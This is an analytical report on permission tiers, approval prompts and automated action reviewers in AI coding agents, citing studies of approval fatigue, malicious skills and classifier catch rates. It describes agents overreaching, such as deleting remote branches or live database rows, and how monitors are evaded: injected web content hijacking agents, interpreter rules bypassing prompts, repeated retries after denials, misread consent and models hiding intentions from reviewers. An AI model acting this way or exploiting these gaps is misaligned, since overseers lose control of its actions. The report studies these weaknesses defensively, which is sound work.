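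Of the 25 mechanisms tested, 16 behaved as the analysis predicted. Seven behaved somewhat differently, including one where the analysis had suggested that a resumed session would get its old permissions back, but the permission mode did not carry over. The verdicts on the last two changed from missing to degraded. If the 84 untested verdicts were wrong at the same rate, two in 25, about seven would change, and roughly half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. That projection is rough because the researchers chose to test the mechanisms whose documentation left the most doubt.

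Li and colleagues found that a check in one tool often did not cover the other ways of reaching the same resource. Some of the tiers these products offer therefore fail the second condition, enforcement on every path. x86 had a similar problem, because its page-table bit left ring 1 with access that another check was supposed to deny.

Sub-agents provided no lower tier either. The researchers tested whether a sub-agent could write outside the project folder in three permission modes of each product. In all 45 runs, it could do so exactly when its parent could. This is consistent with Surapani and colleagues' rule, which only forbids an agent from passing on more authority than it has. But a sub-agent that only has to summarize a web page still starts with the same write access as its parent.

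In some cases, the model compensated for a missing check. If a person changes a file after an agent has read it, the agent may overwrite the change. Only Claude Code's file-writing tool checked for this, yet the model preserved the change in all 99 valid runs, usually because it read the file again. A different model might be less careful, and testers who only observe a well-behaved model can mistake its habits for enforcement.

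The experiments cover one model and specific product versions, with no person present to answer prompts. Even when all five repetitions agree, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 5 / (5 + 1.96²), or about 57%, so the results cannot rule out frequent exceptions.

The study's title is too strong for some settings. In the default mode the researchers tested, Codex ran commands in an operating-system sandbox, with less authority than the user has. Li and colleagues accept that sandboxes and prompts limit what an agent can do, but object that neither creates a second privilege level inside the agent, where the user's request, a web page and a downloaded skill can all lead to actions with the same permissions. The products' tiers apply to a whole session, not to individual parts of it such as a semi-trusted connector.

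### Four tiers for skills

A scheme that grades each skill separately would address this objection. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, propose one with four tiers, based on a review of 65 papers about skills:

1. **Metadata only:** the agent sees the skill's name and description.
2. **Instruction access:** the agent also reads the skill's instructions.
3. **Supervised execution:** the skill can act, but each action needs the user's approval or runs in a restricted sandbox.
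4. **Autonomous execution:** the skill acts without approval for each step, within limits set in advance.

An untrusted skill would start in tier 1. A skill that behaved well in tier 3 over many uses could move up to tier 4, and a single violation would move it back down.

Tier 2 is the weak point. It is meant to let a skill inform the agent without acting, so a recipe-planning skill could provide instructions for building a shopping list but could not place an order. However, the same model reads the instructions and chooses the tool calls. If the instructions include placing the order, the model may do it with tools it already has. Jiang and colleagues therefore say that tier 2 degrades to tier 3 unless the architecture separates reading from acting. The harness would have to block tools while the model reads the skill and require approval through a separate channel before any tool runs.

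Without that separation, the four declared tiers are effectively three, because tiers 2 and 3 allow the same actions. If tier 3 relies on approval and the user approves every request, tier 3 also becomes the same as tier 4. That leaves two tiers, one in which the agent's only information about a skill is that it exists, and another in which the skill can do whatever the preset limits allow.

The boundary above tier 1 also needs protection. The model reads a skill's description, so someone could write one to persuade the agent to load the skill at a higher tier. Jiang and colleagues say that the harness must control every move between tiers without relying on the skill's self-description.

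Jiang and colleagues' main case shows why a tier between ignoring a skill and trusting it would be useful. Security researchers found 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, within weeks of its opening, and 677 of them came from a single account. OpenClaw ran skills' code with all the agent's system permissions, so one malicious skill could reach passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Jiang and colleagues propose the four-tier model but do not report testing it against skills like these.

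### Building tiers outside the model

This evidence does not rule out a middle tier for agents. Li and colleagues rate seven kinds of check that work outside the model, including programs that inspect each tool call before it runs, as safe from tampering and impossible to bypass on the routes the checks cover. They rate three of these, including sandboxes, as verifiable too. A maker can use such checks to give all or part of a session a fixed set of permissions that the model cannot override.

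Pirch and colleagues make the same case from their study of OpenClaw and similar agents. They assume an attacker may control the model completely and argue that the harness should still enforce its rules. For example, it could run each skill in a fresh context with only the data and permissions it needs. The agents they examined do parts of this. IronClaw runs some tools in WebAssembly, a format for confined programs, where they can reach only the agent's working folder and an approved list of web addresses. Tools that arrive through a connector run without this confinement. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox and filters its network traffic, which covers more routes but doesn't separate one skill from another.

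Codex's newer permission profiles, which are still in beta, let users define tiers of their own. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives the example of a profile for editing a project. The agent's commands can write to the project folder but cannot read files that hold passwords and keys, and they can connect only to listed websites. A rule for a specific path overrides one for a broader path. If two rules name the same path, "deny" beats "write" and "write" beats "read". A user can therefore close off a documents folder and reopen one folder inside it:

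| Path | Rule | Result for the agent's commands |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | deny | they cannot read or change anything here |
| Documents/codex | write | they can read and change files here |

Custom profiles don't have to be ranked, so two profiles can each allow something the other forbids, such as a website in one and a folder in the other. This comes much closer than three fixed levels can to meeting the fourth condition, a match with what a component needs. But as with Java's permissions, somebody has to work out and write the list. OpenAI reduces this work by letting users start from the read-only or workspace profile, but not full access, and change only what differs.

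Profiles also apply only to commands that run on the user's computer, while a calendar connector does most of its work on a remote server. A local sandbox can block the connection, but once it allows the connector to reach the calendar service, it generally can't distinguish a request to add an event from a request to delete one. The calendar service has to do that through the access token it issues to the connector.

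## Approval prompts: how asking turns into allowing

When no rule covers an action, an agent can ask the user. Most coding agents have an ask-first tier between read-only and full access. It is the easiest middle tier to build, because nobody has to list permissions beforehand. The user judges each action as it comes up, so an approval can match exactly what the task needs. But the tier works only if the prompts keep appearing and the user keeps reading them.

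### From one approval to a standing rule

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in Claude Code's Manual mode. The ask-first tier can disappear in a few steps, each of them reasonable:

1. The agent wants to run a test script written in Python. Claude Code shows the command, and the user reads it and approves.
2. The agent changes the code and runs the script with different options, then runs another script. Each command differs from the last, so each causes a new prompt. The user approves them with less and less attention.
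3. The user can also allow an action from then on, which saves a rule. UpGuard (2026), a security company that studied these rules, explains that a rule has to cover similar commands as well as identical ones to be useful. In practice, Claude Code may suggest allowing Python with any arguments. The user accepts.
4. The agent can now run any Python program without asking, including one it has just written. Such a program can delete files, read passwords or send data to another computer.
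5. Prompts for other commands still interrupt the user but no longer protect much. The user starts the next session in bypass mode, with prompts off.

UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Each file listed the permissions that a user had granted for one project. Many of the rules were very broad:

| Command allowed without asking | Share of files | What the agent can do with it |
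|---|---|---|
| find | 29.0% | search for files, and run any other command through an option called -exec |
| rm | 22.2% | delete files |
| curl | 21.3% | download from any web address or send data to it |
| git push | 19.7% | publish changes to the code |
| python | 14.5% | run any Python program |
| node | 14.4% | run any JavaScript program |
| bash | 2.6% | run any shell command |

A user who allows "find" probably thinks of it as a search tool, but the rule can let the agent run any shell command. Only 1.1% of the files had any deny rules. Programmers normally keep these files out of public projects, so the people in this sample may have been less careful than most.

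Anthropic's data on all its users shows the same pattern. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of people actively using the command-line version in June 2026 had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had a rule for a language interpreter such as Python or Node, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing every command. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

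These figures are much higher than UpGuard's from January, partly because Anthropic counted users while UpGuard counted projects. A user with a broad rule in one of their ten projects counts fully in Anthropic's figure, but only one of their ten files counts in UpGuard's. Rules also accumulate. UpGuard notes that a rule for Python stays in the settings once a user has added it.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes people who silenced the prompt for just one harmless command. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is a better measure of how common it is to work without prompts.

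OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour among Codex users. Some switch to full access, some write rules that are too broad, and some approve commands they don't fully understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command that began with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. People who work at an AI company presumably know more than most about what agents can do, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause.

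*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, reports that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts the agent to do. Narrower rules avoid some of this. Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* describes a built-in Claude Code skill that searches up to 50 recent sessions for read-only commands that appeared at least three times, then adds up to 20 of them to the project's allow rules. The skill leaves out commands that could run arbitrary code, so it is safer than a rule that allows Python, but it cannot stop the prompts for the test scripts in the example.

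### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. Anthropic says most of the requests are probably safe, but it thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex.

Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless, and most requests seem to be. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that only 0.8% of the tool calls in an Anthropic study of agent autonomy appeared irreversible. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that 720 would have asked the user for approval in manual mode. OpenAI's automated reviewer rejected seven of those, or about one in 100.

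A short calculation shows how little the approval rate reveals. Let *d* be the share of prompts that request something dangerous, *h* the share of dangerous requests that users refuse, and *f* the share of harmless requests that they refuse. Then:

refusal rate = *d* × *h* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

Two groups of users can approve the same share of prompts and get very different protection from the ask-first tier. Suppose that 1% of requests are dangerous. One group refuses all of the dangerous requests and 2% of the harmless ones. The other approves all of the dangerous requests and refuses 3% of the harmless ones. Both groups approve about 97% of prompts, but the tier stops every dangerous request for the first group and none for the second. Measuring how often users refuse dangerous requests therefore requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

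### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

To measure *h*, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

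The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time (95% confidence interval about 11.5% to 15.7%). They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all requests. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but late in a session the testers seem to have been hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than users are to refuse any command.

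Habituation would produce this decline, because people who see the same kind of prompt many times, nearly always for something harmless, learn to answer without reading. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and some may have been tired. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous command, so the figures can't separate these explanations.

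It is also unclear how well the results apply to real work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. In a familiar project, a programmer might recognize the name of a production database and stop. On the other hand, people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated. The test commands were also clearly dangerous, while dangerous commands in real work may look routine. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands programmers catch in their own projects. The drop during a session is more likely to carry over, because the setting was equally artificial throughout.

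Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and reported that auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Other companies that describe approval fatigue have a similar interest. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but they were introducing an automated reviewer for Cursor, a competing coding tool.

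University researchers with no such product found a weaker version of the same pattern (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*). They interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee described having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

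These answers are hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, unless people overstate their care or careful reading often isn't enough. Both explanations are plausible, and many agent prompts give even a careful reader little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Prompts for file edits are more informative because they can show the proposed changes.

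*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives "python3 setup.py" as an example of an uninformative prompt. The command looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains. The study examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to their files. Some reports involved both. The reports show ways that approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because people seldom report approvals that turned out well.

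### Questions that people still answer

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan usually appears once per task and is in ordinary language. It also describes the work the agent would do, and the user probably already has an opinion about what that should be.

Session logs collected by outside researchers support this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. The step in which the agent presents a finished plan made up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Some of that excess occurs because the agent waits for the user at that step, regardless of the quality of the question. The sample also consists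 of early adopters, and about 16% of sessions come from the logging tool company's own project.

The 39% figure is good evidence that people read plans, but not that they would notice one harmful step in a plan that otherwise looked right. A user may reject a plan because it leaves out a feature or uses the wrong library, and rejecting it causes only a short delay. Anthropic planted harmful steps in prompts, but nobody has done the same with plans.

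Approving a plan can also stop later prompts. Claude Code then offers to carry out the work in auto mode or to ask about each edit. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, the first option switches to bypass mode instead. The user may think carefully about the plan and then give up the chance to judge individual actions. Ordinary shell prompts now include a similar option that approves the command and moves the session to auto mode.

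People can judge individual actions well under favourable conditions. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had assigned, and seven went further, such as reading their bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

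One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 60% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, so they were clearly reading the prompts. Their answers also depended on what was at stake. 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were traveling. Paying attention was easier for this group than for a programmer using a coding agent, because they saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were ones they might want to refuse. Someone who might want to refuse only one action in a hundred gains much less from reading each prompt carefully.

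But reducing the number of prompts did not by itself lead to better decisions. Another 35 people began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but these people approved 67% of the prompts they saw for unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who saw every prompt. Yan warns against attributing this difference simply to the rules, because each person's choices determined which prompts they saw.

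The "never" rules were more reliable. There were only 16, and they automatically blocked 31 unrequested actions. People who chose "ask" were postponing the decision, and they usually ended up allowing the action.

Programmers also have limits they could turn into firm rules. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said the same about root access. Yet hardly any of the settings files in UpGuard's collection contained a deny rule. Many people apparently rely on noticing the prompt, even for things they have already decided to refuse.

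Some users replace approval with monitoring. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reproduced by The Greek Courier, found that experienced Claude Code users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this partly to growing trust and partly to people adjusting a product that asked about everything by default. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents while the agents worked. Monitoring can correct an agent heading in the wrong direction, but it can't replace a permission tier for irreversible actions, because the user may see a deletion only after it has happened.

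### How far the ask-first tier has collapsed

The ask-first tier has collapsed if it lets through the same actions as full access. For Claude Code in mid-2026, that depends on how a person used it:

| Use of Claude Code | What still separates ask-first from full access | State of the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts in bypass mode (25% of interactive sessions) | nothing, because the session doesn't use ask-first | collapsed |
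| User allows all shell commands or an interpreter (about 48% of active command-line users) | prompts for actions the rule doesn't cover, which a program can carry out instead | collapsed against hostile instructions, but still some protection against accidents |
| User answers each prompt | whatever the user refuses: 3% of requests in practice, and 14% of dangerous ones in the experiment | weak, and weaker late in a session |

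These groups overlap, so their shares can't be added together. The middle row needs the most careful interpretation. If a hostile web page takes control of an agent that may run any Python program, the agent can use Python to delete files without triggering the prompt for the deletion command, so a user with that rule has little more protection against an attacker than in bypass mode. An agent that makes a mistake is more likely to use the ordinary deletion command, which triggers the prompt and gives the user a chance to stop it.

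For people who still answer each prompt, the tier remains technically separate from full access, but it may protect them very little. If the experiment's rates held in real work, about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands would get through, rising to about 95 after 50 prompts, compared with all 100 under full access.

The ask-first tier therefore fails the third condition, that a tier take little effort to operate, since a large share of Claude Code's users moved to broader permissions. An interpreter rule also breaks the second condition, because it opens a path that the remaining prompts don't cover. Anthropic has since made automated review the default, and Cursor has done so for new users. The June figures describe behavior before that change, so they don't measure how many people still rely on prompts.

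A company can test whether the approval tier works for its own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if people approve requests as a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings indicate. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and reviewing a sample of their decisions for quality. It also recommends mixing harmless but materially incorrect proposals in with the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. This is close to what Anthropic did with its testers, but it would measure how often people catch bad proposals while doing their own jobs, with their own files at stake.

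## Automated reviewers as the middle tier

An automated reviewer, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, replaces the user in the ask-first tier. It checks each action as it comes up, so nobody has to read a permission prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Amazon all offered one in their coding agents by November 2026.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug and "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and colleagues may share the copies on a server, called remote branches. Anthropic described the design of auto mode in March, and Anthropic's current documentation adds later changes. Together they give this sequence for each action:

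1. Claude Code applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules, which settle most of the actions they cover.
2. File reads and searches run without review, because they cannot change anything. So do most edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo through version control. The agent can therefore find and fix the bug before the classifier reviews anything.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and connector calls. The classifier first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to allow the action, it runs.
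4. If the first answer is to block, the classifier gets the same material again and reasons step by step before it answers. This second stage reverses most of the needless blocks.
5. If the classifier still blocks the action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. Deleting the remote branches would stop here, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.
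6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes.

The classifier reads the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for an action, and removes tool results so that text on a hostile web page cannot reach the classifier directly. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or guessed. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

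Sub-agents need extra checks because their instructions come from the main agent but look like a user's request to a classifier. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, each action during the work, and the whole record before the main agent reads the sub-agent's report.

Users see a single mode in the status bar, but Claude Code treats actions within it in several ways:

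- Reads and ordinary project edits run at once.
- Other actions run if the classifier approves them.
- The user can clear some blocks by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch. The approval normally covers one action.
- The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. Anthropic calls this a hard denial. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.
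- Connector tools that require a person's involvement always prompt the user.

The mode contains more effective tiers than the menu shows, which is the opposite of a collapse. It also suits a semi-trusted tool such as a calendar connector better than a local sandbox does, because a classifier can compare each call with what the user asked for. However, the classifier makes a new comparison for each call, so the connector never gets a fixed set of rights that someone could inspect in advance.

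### Anthropic's results

In March, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent tried something dangerous that the user had not authorized, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
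| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool much less disruptive but lets through more of the dangerous actions. At a false-block rate of 8.5%, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. The 17% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions. If the classifier missed nine of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

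The August results looked better. In the experiment with 1,053 planted dangerous commands, professional testers caught 13.6% and the classifier blocked 89% (937). The classifier's rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

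The catch rates of 83% in March and 89% in August are not directly comparable, because both the classifier and the test material changed. The 52 March cases came from agents trying to help, so the conversation often contained something that resembled permission. The August commands replaced unrelated prompts and were clearly dangerous, so the classifier presumably had less trouble working out whether the user had agreed. Anthropic also didn't publish a false-block rate for the August test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% figure belongs to an earlier version.

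The flagged-session data measure harm per session rather than blocks per command, and they cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had picked out. Suppose that manual approval and auto mode each had ten seriously harmful sessions out of the same total. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, the harmful shares would be about 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and people who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The reported harmful share was lower for auto mode, but much of the difference could come from how the sessions were selected.

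Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore did not come only from learning the examples Apollo had shared.

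### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex already had a sandbox when OpenAI added Auto-review in April, so this reviewer has a narrower job. When the agent asks to go outside the sandbox, Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits.

This reviewer receives more input than Anthropic's classifier does. It can read the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. It can therefore find out where a job's name came from, but hostile text in a tool result can also reach it. After a denial, Codex tells the agent to find a safer way or ask the user, and forbids it from pursuing the same outcome through a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's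 turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again.

In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative sample of Codex actions, the agent found another way after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, and it denied 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. The 99.1% figure is less reassuring if users approve by reflex, because some of the requests they approved would then be harmful and the reviewer should deny them.

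Trajectory Labs, a testing company, compared the two products for Anthropic in July. It tried to hijack agents by putting hostile content in material they read, with ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 succeeded with Auto-review and 137 with full access, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test reveals little about Claude's classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts on Claude succeeded even in bypass mode. The attacks were also built against an older Claude model, the test left out both companies' own browser protections, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new Auto-review shortly before the results appeared.

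The ChatGPT desktop app now labels Auto-review "Approve for me". According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, users must first enable it in the settings, and OpenAI recommends starting most tasks in the mode that asks a person. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* says the checks are free for anyone signed in with a ChatGPT account.

Other makers differ most in what they do with a doubtful action:

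| Product | What the reviewer checks | What happens if it doesn't approve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | actions that the rules and the safe list don't settle | blocks, and the agent tries another way |
| Codex, Auto-review | requests to go beyond the sandbox or use certain connector tools | denies, and the agent tries another way or asks |
| GitHub Copilot, Assisted | requests to run a command, access a path or open a web address | asks the user |
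| Amazon's Kiro, Approve for me | actions that no rule covers | blocks if it judges them unsafe, asks if it is unsure |

In Copilot, the model can only reduce the number of prompts, since any action it doesn't classify as clearly safe still goes to a person. A company's administrators can also block the allow-all mode and keep Assisted (GitHub, 2026). A ban on full access is easier to impose when employees have an alternative that seldom interrupts them.

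Amazon's figures suggest that approval habits are much the same outside Anthropic. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that users approved 97.1% of requests in one week of internal sessions, almost exactly the rate in Claude Code. When Amazon's staff tried the reviewer, permission rules decided about 70% of actions. Of the rest, the reviewer handled roughly 97% without asking, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. Half of the reviews took less than a second.

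### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewers of either kind make mistakes and use up time, so a simple model helps to compare them. Let:

- *p* be the chance that a request would cause harm if it ran
- *L* be the loss from that harm
- *c* be the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer stops
- *h* be the cost of one review
- *f* be the share of harmless requests that the reviewer blocks
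- *B* be the cost of each such false block

If every request runs, the expected loss per request is *p* × *L*. With a reviewer, the expected cost is:

(1 − *c*) × *p* × *L* + *h* + *f* × (1 − *p*) × *B*

Subtracting one from the other gives the condition under which review beats plain allowing:

*c* × *p* × *L* > *h* + *f* × (1 − *p*) × *B*

If one request in 1,000 would cause a loss of $1,000, the expected loss is $1 per request, and each percentage point of catch rate saves one cent per request. At $60 an hour, a person who spends five seconds on a prompt costs 8.3 cents. Early in a session, the testers' catch rate was about 17%, so a person's review would prevent 17 cents of loss and be worth doing. After 50 prompts, the rate was about 5%, so a review would prevent 5 cents of loss and cost more than it saves. For simplicity, these figures assume that people never refuse a harmless request.

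For a classifier, *h* is 2 cents, assuming one second of waiting at the same hourly rate (1.7 cents) and 0.3 cents for computing. *B* is 50 cents, assuming a false block takes 30 seconds to sort out. The costs are assumptions and the catch rates come from different tests, so the table shows rough sizes and does not rank products.

| Reviewer | *c* | *f* | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Cost of false blocks | Net benefit |
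|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 17% | 0 | 17¢ | 8.3¢ | 0 | 8.7¢ |
| Person, after 50 prompts | 5% | 0 | 5¢ | 8.3¢ | 0 | −3.3¢ |
| Claude Code's classifier, March | 83% | 0.4% | 83¢ | 2¢ | 0.2¢ | 80.8¢ |
| Codex's Auto-review, April | 90.3% | 0.9% | 90.3¢ | 2¢ | 0.4¢ | 87.9¢ |

The classifier's advantage doesn't depend much on the assumed costs. Its review would still be worthwhile if only one request in about 38,000 were harmful, while a person's early review would be worthwhile only if at least one in about 2,000 were. Five seconds is also a low estimate for a person who is busy when the prompt appears. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished sets of changes in the morning. One unanswered prompt could have held up that work all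 night.

The model also helps explain the two-stage design. Used alone, the first stage would catch 93.4% of overreaching actions instead of 83%. That improvement is worth 10.4 cents per request in this example, but the first stage alone would also block about 8 more harmless requests in every 100. Adding the second stage is therefore worthwhile only if a false block costs more than about $1.28. If harmful requests are ten times rarer, the threshold falls to 13 cents. Anthropic's choice makes sense if harmful requests are much rarer than one in 1,000, or if needless blocks are more disruptive than the example assumes.

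Having a person check everything the classifier allows would achieve little. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, or 0.6% of the total. Catching those is worth 0.6 cents per request, far less than the value of five seconds of a person's time. Asking a person only about doubtful requests is more promising. If one in 50 of those were harmful, the expected loss would be $20 per request, and a person who caught only 5% of the harmful ones would prevent $1 of it. This supports Kiro's approach of sending about 2% of reviewed actions to the user, though Yan's study is a warning that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better decisions.

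But averages can obscure the worst cases. A leaked signing key or a deleted customer database can cost millions, and a company may be unable to absorb that loss, even if it rarely occurs. People who rely on a reviewer may also give their agents longer and riskier tasks, which raises *p* and *L* for everything the reviewer misses.

### Shared blind spots

When one model checks another, both may fail to recognize the same danger, because the reviewer often comes from the same company as the agent and has learned from similar material. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if their errors always coincided.

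Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two models have different jobs. An agent trying to finish a task has a reason to treat a boundary as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Anthropic's 52 cases support this. The agent had decided to take every one of those actions, but a classifier from the same family of models blocked 83% of them, so their blind spots are far from completely shared. However, the sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it would omit any danger that the agent, the classifier and the employees all missed.

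People and models also miss some of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so some commands were evidently harder for both.

### Misread consent

In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the shared history. The classifier treated the request as permission, although the user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for later actions of the same kind.

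Anthropic reported in March that every change of wording it had tried in the classifier's instructions did more harm than good. The current rules are stricter as written, since an approval must name the specific danger and usually expires after one action. Hard denials avoid the problem for data leaks because they apply even when the user consents. But a model still has to interpret the user's words and categorize the action. Anthropic has not published a new error rate for real overreaching actions since it tightened these rules.

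The best argument for keeping some permission prompts is that users don't have to guess what they themselves want. This applies mainly to actions whose acceptability depends on intentions the user never wrote down, such as deleting a branch that a colleague may still need.

### No guarantee

Neither company presents its reviewer as a security boundary. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Trębacz and colleagues, who don't expect reviewers of this type ever to provide firm guarantees, report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. The harness can meet the reference monitor standard of checking every action before it runs, on the routes it covers. In Claude Code, for example, an action doesn't run if Anthropic's server returns no verdict. But nobody can verify in advance that the verdict will be right.

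Repeated attempts increase the risk. If the classifier caught 83% of harmful attempts and each verdict were independent, an agent would get at least one through in three attempts 43% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure may be lower, but the calculation shows why both products limit the number of denials. In March, Claude Code ended any unattended run that reached the limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, which keeps false blocks from ending long jobs but gives a persistent agent more chances.

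Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it misses harm that an agent can do inside it. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model that deliberately hid its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent. They recommend other safeguards for that case, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

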